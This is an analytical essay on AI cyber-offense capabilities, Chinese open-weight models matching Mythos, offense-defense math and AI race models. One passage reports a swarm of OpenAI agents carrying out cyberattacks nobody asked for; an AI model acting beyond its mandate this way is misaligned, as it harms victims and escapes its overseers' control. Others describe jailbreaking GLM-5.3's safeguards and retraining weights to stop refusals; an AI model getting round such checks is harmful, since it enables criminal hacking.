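Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese company 360 Security Technology, told a Beijing conference in June that China needed its own Mythos. *Mutually assured disruption* (Shen, 2026) reports his complaint that American organizations could scan Chinese systems with the model while China couldn't "catch a glimpse" of it. Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said a Chinese equivalent would provide "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability". His company sells security software, so it would probably gain from a national effort to build such a model.

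An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that an enemy told about a secret software flaw will fix it, whereas a missile in a silo still works after its owner has revealed it. A government can threaten a cyberattack without revealing the flaw, and a rival that knows the government has a Mythos-class model may well believe the threat. But the victim of a cyberattack often can't tell who was responsible, which makes it harder to threaten retaliation.

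In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that officials, too, privately feared the model could become an offensive weapon, even as China promoted open AI to the world. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made the concern public in an official journal. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen said that some countries could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China or mention China's own hacking.

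Days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for software flaws. The group, which apparently included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, found several zero-days in a major security product. So even a company that restricts access to its models can't fully control who uses them.

Nothing in these reactions suggests that China considered attacking Anthropic's data centers, although the theory of deterrence by sabotage might lead us to expect it to. Zhou's answer to an American lead was to catch up, and Chinese companies were already doing so.

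### Did a Chinese model match Mythos in June?

On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. Two weeks later Mallett wrote that China had "finally caught up" with Mythos on cybersecurity.

One much-discussed test behind such claims came from the security company Semgrep. *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) compared models on a single kind of flaw, in which a website shows you another user's records if you change an identification number. Despite the title, Mythos was not among the models tested. The test used a score called F1, which rewards a tool for finding real flaws and penalizes it for false alarms. If software has 20 flaws and a tool reports ten, of which seven are real, the tool scores 47 percent.

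GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 37 percent with an older Claude model and 28 percent with newer ones, although Semgrep reports 32 percent for Claude Code in its text. Semgrep's own system, which guides a model to the relevant parts of the code, scored 61 percent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The same model scored only 20 percent in a different setup, so the software around the model evidently mattered a great deal. Semgrep warned that the results came from one task, one dataset and one run.

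eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes another test, by the company Graphistry, in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems. That made it the best open-weight model in the test and put it level with some proprietary setups, but Graphistry's own system, using a Claude model, solved 35.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the source of the percentages in the table. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build an attack from a known flaw in Chrome's code. The other test consists of difficult hacking puzzles.

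| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 was well behind Mythos on both. It was also behind two publicly available American models, although CAISI tested those without some of the safeguards that ordinary users face. So the June headlines were wrong about turning flaws into attacks, the ability that had worried Anthropic most.

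They were more accurate about the speed of catch-up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did best on short tasks and trailed further on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from the recent lag whether open models would soon repeat the large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

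### August: the gap narrows

Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, raised the open-weight score on ExploitBench to 32 percent in a later test by CAISI. Then on 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the company's results. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

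So by August the two countries' best models were about equal on one test of finding flaws but still unequal at exploiting them. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score was close to the 57.2 that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though the two tests may have used different setups. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai, agree that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines many tests and gives a slightly less favorable assessment. If he measured the lag from the August launch, his estimate puts GLM-5.3 a little behind Mythos Preview.

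Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, much as Anthropic had done. An AI governance researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons. Z.ai argued that tools for cyber defense should also reach open-source developers and small teams, which Glasswing had mostly left out.

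This argument has some merit. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. A hospital or a volunteer programmer can now run a similar search without needing an invitation from Anthropic or sending private code to an outside company.

Criminals can run GLM-5.3 too. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. An attacker doesn't need these techniques with an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that soon after GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how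 easily they could get around its safeguards.

A supplier of open weights also gives up any influence over their users. Kinsella thought a state dependent on one arms supplier might behave more cautiously for fear of a cutoff. Nobody can cut off access to a file that thousands of people have already copied, and the developer can't see what they do with it. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that this makes attacks with Chinese AI harder to trace, and cites a Taiwanese security firm that saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after adopting DeepSeek and other open models.

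But these were particular groups, and what happened to them may not have happened everywhere. In September Martin said that flaw reports had reached record levels since June, but that nobody had yet observed a proportionate rise in cyberattacks. That is mildly encouraging for defenders, but GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only a few weeks.

### When both sides find more flaws

Suppose AI makes attackers and defenders equally better at finding flaws. Does the offense-defense balance then stay where it was?

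In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied the more general question of how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more. According to the summary in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that extra investment tends to help attackers while overall investment is low and defenders once it is high.

For example, if a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *x*, the attacker will find an average of 20*x*(1 − *x*) flaws that the defender misses. This number is small when both search badly, because the attacker finds few flaws. It is larger when both search fairly well, because the attacker finds many flaws and the defender still misses many. It falls close to zero when both search extremely well, because the defender misses almost none.

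That calculation assumes the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. The last two columns of the table relax this assumption. If the defender fixes only a fraction *f* of its discoveries in time, the number of flaws open to attack is 20*x*(1 − *fx*).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Open flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | If it fixes 90 percent | If it fixes half |
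|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 10.0 |

If defenders patch every flaw they find, equal progress in finding flaws eventually favors them. But if they patch no more than half, equal progress only makes things worse for them, however good the tools become. An attacker often needs just one unpatched flaw. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and each side has a 90 percent chance of finding any given one. Even if the defender patches everything it finds, the attacker has about an 85 percent chance of finding at least one flaw the defender missed. That falls to 18 percent when each side has a 99 percent chance of finding any given flaw.

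Fixing a flaw means writing a patch, testing it and getting every user to install it. AI speeds up finding flaws more obviously than it speeds up getting users to install patches. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch by comparing the old and new versions of the program. ExploitBench sets a similar task by giving the model both the flawed program and the fix.

The value of a head start therefore depends on how much patching defenders finish before it ends. Suppose there are 20 flaws, and defenders find each with probability 0.9 while attackers find each with probability 0.1. If defenders fix half of what they find, about one flaw is open to attack on average. Once attackers catch up, almost ten are, but only 1.8 would be if defenders had fixed everything they found by then. The number of flaws fixed through Glasswing would therefore be a better measure of whether the five months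 were enough than the 10,000 discovered.

### The same model with different budgets

Two sides with the same model can still use different amounts of computing power to run it. Suppose each unit of computing power has a 0.5 probability of finding any flaw that remains. Three units then find a given flaw with probability 0.875. Assume again that the defender fixes everything it finds.

| Attacker's units | Defender's units | Open flaws |
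|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 8.8 |

A large software company can probably outspend most criminals, and one patch from it protects millions of customers. But a town council or small open-source project may spend nothing on searching for flaws, while a foreign intelligence agency spends a lot. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the same objection to relying on Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, which helps only if organizations invest in defense. Cheaper models reduce the cost for both attackers and defenders. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude models it matched. Publishing a model's weights leaves the American lead in computing power intact.

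The assumption that the two sides search independently is also doubtful, because if both run the same model on the same program, they will tend to find the same flaws. If they find exactly the same flaws, the attacker knows of none that the defender doesn't, and only the speed of patching matters. This overlap favors symmetric access. It may be safer for both sides to have the same model than different models of equal quality, although an attacker could retrain its copy to search in places the original tends to miss.

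Some technologies stay dangerous even when everyone has very capable AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that can't easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. Programmers can correct a software flaw once they know about it, so equal access might eventually work for software even if it would be reckless in biology. But programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws, so defenders have to keep finding and fixing them.

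### Two rivals that both attack and defend

The United States and China are each both an attacker and a defender. If both have the same tools, each knows of some secret flaws in the other's systems, and the table of patching rates applies to both countries.

Those stocks of flaws become less useful as the other side gets better at searching. Suppose a country finds each flaw with probability 0.5 and expects its rival's chance of finding and fixing it to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Out of every 20 flaws, the number that the country alone can use will fall from five to one on average. This gives it some reason to use them before they disappear, as in a preventive war, though it would usually use them to steal information rather than to start a war. The motive is strongest while the rival is catching up, and a defender-first release strengthens it because the release is meant to help defenders find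 and fix flaws sooner. That may be acceptable here, since the alternative is to leave the flaws open.

In the model of offensive advantage that Trager developed with R. Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe, a state's welfare is lowest when attackers have the moderate advantage that Trager ranks worst. Welfare is higher when attackers have very little advantage, because defense is cheap, and when they have a very large one, partly because extra defense then achieves so little that states spend less on it.

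Suppose that, in the example with 20 flaws, the worst level of offensive advantage corresponds to three flaws known only to the attacker. As both sides' chance of finding a flaw rises from zero to one, they reach that level at about 0.18 and again at about 0.82. Steady, equal progress would therefore take them through the worst conditions twice, with an easier period in between.

I doubt that the easier period would exist for cyberattacks. States in the model benefit from a large offensive advantage partly because it makes wars short and decisive. But a country that shuts down its rival's power grid captures nothing, and the rival can do the same to it the following week. If a large advantage for attackers only means more attacks, welfare would keep falling until defenders were well ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the general question of how to steer this balance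 toward safety as open.

### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

A second case of restricted access became public on 5 December 2026, this time involving knowledge about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

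According to the statement, the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the American standards agency. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The government's statements were harder to interpret. On 2 December, three federal bodies jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a separate notice. Both statements could be true if the attacks are serious but few people can carry them out. A foreign government couldn't tell from them how worried to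 be, or whether American spies could already read its messages.

One argument against withholding the methods is that openness about software usually helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity pushes programmers to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) attributes this argument to the legal scholar Peter Swire. The argument is weaker here because replacing cryptography takes much longer than patching a browser. In terms of the earlier table, defenders would have fixed very little by the time attackers had read the methods.

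Announcing that the weaknesses exist also has a drawback, because other laboratories now know there is something to find, much as every government learned in August 1945 that an atomic bomb would work. The companies presumably accepted this because an unexplained warning would have persuaded few organizations to move faster.

### How long does exclusive access last?

The best evidence from Mythos suggests that exclusive access lasts about four to seven months, based on how long open-weight models took to match the best closed ones. It lasted even less time among American companies. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5, also from April, beat Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles, although it was well behind on ExploitBench.

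The cryptographic findings suggest that a discovery may be no easier to keep exclusive than a model. Two leading laboratories reached similar results within what they call "recent months", apparently independently. This makes luck or rare talent a less likely explanation, and makes it more likely that anyone with a good enough model can do the same. The companies seem to agree, since they note in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

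We can't say when another country's laboratory could make the same discoveries. The companies haven't said whether they found exactly the same weaknesses or how far apart the discoveries were. The lag of four to seven months comes from tests of hacking, and new mathematics may take longer to copy. If that lag applies and the discoveries date from the autumn, another country's laboratory could have them by the spring or early summer of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving to safer cryptography around then, but many banks, hospitals and governments would probably still be working on it.

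The remedy, unlike Mythos, was available to everyone from the start. NIST's post-quantum standards are public, so a Chinese bank can adopt them as freely as an American one, or use a Chinese standard based on similar mathematics. But new standards protect only new messages. If the weaknesses affect encryption and not just digital signatures, a government that knows the method could still read messages it intercepted from rivals and stored before they switched.

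## AI companies with nearly equal models

Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar discoveries in cryptography, and their public models are about equally capable. Conflict between companies like these takes the form of a race, in which each releases models sooner than it otherwise would and spends less time making them safe because it expects to fall behind if it waits. If both do too little safety work, they could endanger everyone, whereas two equal armies mainly endanger each other and the people around them.

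### OpenAI's founding argument

OpenAI's founders thought the greater danger was a few people controlling AI. When they launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) quotes that wording, as does Popular Science's article from the launch, *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*. The copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) reads "as possible", without "safely". The founders also planned to share any patents with the world and encourage researchers to publish their work.

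Elon Musk, one of the two co-chairs, explained the reasoning in an interview that year. He argued that if everyone has powerful AI, no single person or small group can use it to dominate the rest. This balance-of-power argument works only if AI is about as good at stopping misuse as at enabling it. For software flaws, that depends largely on patching.

OpenAI's commitment to openness didn't last. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company. Willison compared OpenAI's tax filings and found that the 2016 mission statement said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities", a phrase OpenAI dropped in 2018. OpenAI's later mission page promised to spread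 the benefits of artificial general intelligence widely, which is different from spreading the technology.

Money was another reason for the change. By early 2017 the founders believed they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise as a nonprofit. They had announced $1 billion in commitments, but the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk and the others agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it, and he left in February 2018.

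OpenAI now points to the hundreds of millions of people who use its free service as evidence of broad access. Those people can use the model, but they don't get the weights or the research a competitor would need to build on it. Much of the competition OpenAI helped create came from people who left the company. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start their company in 2021, and Musk later founded xAI.

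### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analyzed how openness would affect the AI race in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He agreed with Musk that openness would make a monopoly on the benefits of AI less likely, and he thought its short-term effects were mostly good. But he worried about the final stage, when developers would be close to building AI much smarter than people. If they all had the same algorithms and code, they would differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them would be near the front.

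A developer in a close race can't easily pause. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes another six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is working. A team with a year's lead can do this work and still finish first, but a team with a month's lead can't. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

Adding competitors increases the danger, because it takes only one to go ahead without safeguards. If each competitor independently has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two competitors and 65 percent with ten.

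Some people hoped that many AIs in different hands would keep each other in check. Bostrom doubted this because AIs built from shared code might all have the same flaw in their controls. He was more positive about openness on safety methods and goals, and about letting outsiders supervise a project's plans.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

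A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader has an edge of *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

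*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's edge | Winner's safety if *e* = 1 | If *e* = 0.5 | If *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

When one team has an edge of 0.3 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to 40 percent. If the teams are equal, disaster is certain at any enmity above zero, because each team can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until none are left.

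Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. But sharing technology also shrinks the leader's edge. If sharing cuts the edge from 0.3 to 0.1 and enmity from 1 to 0.25, safety rises from 0.3 to 0.4. If enmity falls only to 0.5, safety drops to 0.2. Complete sharing between teams that still compete removes the edge, and then reducing enmity doesn't help unless enmity falls to zero. A full merger avoids this problem by ending the race.

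Sharing profits could reduce enmity between AI companies without reducing the leader's edge. This is one attraction of a windfall clause, a company's promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. In this model, OpenAI's later promise to spread the benefits of AI is safer than its original plan to spread AI itself, as long as its rivals believe the promise.

The result at parity depends on the strong assumptions that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin, and that the race happens only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every competitor equally. That is reasonable for a global catastrophe, but after a smaller accident the company responsible usually suffers most, which gives it an extra reason to be careful.

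Another assumption of the model is that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by half a unit, the leader could adopt twice as much safety with any given lead. At exact parity, the level of safety would still be zero unless safety didn't reduce speed at all.

### Luck and secrecy

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1 and each of two teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and 2. By their formulas, the average chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It is 33 percent if each knows only its own and 42 percent if each knows both. With five teams that all know one another's capabilities as well as their own, it rises to 67 percent.

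Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. They wrote about states, but the same reasoning can apply to companies. In their version, the team that is ahead after both have chosen their precautions has this chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is low, a team with a small lead often loses by chance. As *m* grows without limit, the better team always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. For two equally capable teams, the model gives a safety level of 2/(*m* × *e*), again capped at 1.

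| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety of two equal teams if *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.04 |

So parity is catastrophic only if a small lead is worth a lot. Similarly, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only in these highly decisive races. Teams that learn they are close cut their precautions, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

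The paper also considers races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for instance through its own risky tests. Safety falls further in these races, because each team bears the burden of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit. This case seems closer to the AI industry, where several companies train and release powerful models whether or not they are in the lead.

Other models differ on whether a close race is the most dangerous kind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that the effect of the gap between competitors depends on how hostile they are. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize it, a larger gap makes the race riskier when hostility is high and safer when it is low. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which even a terrible possible outcome doesn't make everyone careful. The intuition is that if your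 rival will take the same risk whenever you wait, you lose the prize by waiting and don't prevent the catastrophe.

### The near tie of late 2026

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on its index, which combines many benchmarks. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on tasks from Epoch's own work. Google was close behind. It released Gemini 4 Neon that month, its fourth model in seven weeks, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model third.

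The simplest race model predicts that these companies would take almost no precautions, because none has more than a tiny lead. Yet on 12 September the heads of several of them publicly supported slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that morning arguing for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk endorsed it within about an hour, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so later that day.

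Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had acted first. In July, they signed a joint letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. This speedup could make the race more decisive, because a small lead can grow if the company with the slightly better model can use it to build the next one sooner. In an ordinary software market, the company in second place can still do very well.

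The calls for a slowdown partly fit the race model. When two teams are equally capable and enmity is at its maximum, each gets a payoff of zero from racing. If they agreed to take full precautions and each had an even chance of winning, each could expect 0.5. But a team that secretly cut its safety from 1 to 0.99 would win while giving up almost no safety, so each would want a way to check on the other. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. OpenAI and Anthropic committed to this, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.

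A public endorsement commits a company to very little, and these could have less flattering explanations. Berkowitz suggests the companies may have wanted to avoid a harsher crackdown by politicians. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit them. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leader can benefit from a slowdown that preserves its lead, though this doesn't explain why its rivals agreed.

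### Has the tie changed safety work?

The best public evidence is Anthropic's disclosure on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had caused the delay.

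Anthropic's six-week delay counts against the simplest model, because a company in a near tie chose to wait. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead. Six weeks is also only a quarter of the time that Bostrom's imagined safety mechanism would take. A company with a two-year lead might have waited much longer, so the delay doesn't show that close competition is harmless.

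Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. It had already restricted Claude Mythos in April, despite close competition from GPT-5.5. OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026, and Altman said the company had too much safety work to do.

There is less direct evidence of harm from the close race. Amodei says that commercial competition creates a real "race to the bottom", and he is in a good position to know. But measuring the effect would require comparing how long companies tested similar models when their rivals were close and when their rivals were far behind. Release dates alone don't show how long a model was tested. Google may have spent months testing the four models it released in seven weeks, and a company can run several tests at once.

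In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also improve safety. He asks people who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top". In the race model, this means precautions slow a company down less, because a careful company attracts better researchers.

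Amodei admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that staying in the lead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the benefit doesn't justify the acceleration, because Anthropic encourages other companies to copy its speed as well as its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. He also worries that job applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what attracts recruits.

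### A government above the rivals

Fearon's commitment problem is easier to solve for companies than for states, because a government can order every company in its territory to take the same precautions and punish those that cheat, so that none loses ground to the others by complying. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and control the pace of development at the frontier. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

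The law also forbids companies to attack each other. A company that expects a rival to overtake it can cut prices, recruit the rival's staff or file a lawsuit, but it can't lawfully sabotage a data center. So the danger of preventive war largely disappears. But while states might restrain a reckless rival by threatening sabotage, a careful company can't lawfully do that and has to rely on regulators and courts.

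Enmity is probably lower between companies too. Losing a market to another American firm is much less frightening than losing a war, and the July letter shows that many employees of rival companies want the same safeguards. But personal feuds and the enormous sums of money at stake increase enmity.

Antitrust law limits private agreements between competitors because companies that agree to hold back products usually do so at their customers' expense. Anthropic can delay its own model, but a court might find that an agreement with OpenAI to delay both companies' models illegally restricts competition. A shared testing standard would presumably be easier to defend than an agreed release date. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026)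 call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Even if they are right about the companies' motives, a law that imposed the same delay on everyone would achieve the purpose without a private deal.

An American law can't slow Chinese companies, though. Amodei says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects there will pull ahead. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, but in May his company estimated the American lead at several months or more. Unless that lead grows or China also slows down, rules for American companies alone might provide less than half the time he wants.
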